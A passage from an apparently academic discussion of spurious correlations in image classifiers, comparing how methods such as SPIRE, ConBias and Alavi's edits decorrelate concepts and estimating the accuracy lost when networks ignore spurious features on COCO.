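| SPIRE on COCO | 29 selected pairs, each balanced separately | The other pairs and unlabelled concepts |
| Object removal for retrieval | Any labelled object that the program could remove | Probably most pairs, though less strongly |
| ConBias | Combinations that were rarer in one class | Probably many combinations, because it added few images |
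| Alavi's exact edits | All the designated spurious concepts | Only concepts outside the design |
| Objects pasted for CLIP | A small additional object in each photograph | Everything in the original photograph |
| SpuriVerse fine-tuning | Selected misleading features | No attempt at independence |

Only Alavi's experiments included cases where the class was fully independent of every designated spurious concept, and those concepts were at most eight artificial marks, or a background and one other feature. The experiments also show how much accuracy a network can lose on ordinary images by ignoring spurious concepts. In the version with four marks, ERM scored 99.2% on new images that kept the training correlations. A network using only the animals could reach about 73%, so ignoring the marks would lose roughly 26 points. This is an extreme case, because the animals were hard to recognise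 and the marks almost always indicated the correct class.

The much smaller losses in COCO come from methods that corrected only some of the correlations. SPIRE's loss of 0.4 points therefore does not predict the loss from making all 80 kinds of object independent. That loss would probably be largest for small or partly hidden objects. To measure it, a researcher could train one network on scenes with the original correlations and another on equally realistic scenes with independent objects, then test both on ordinary COCO photographs and on UnRel.
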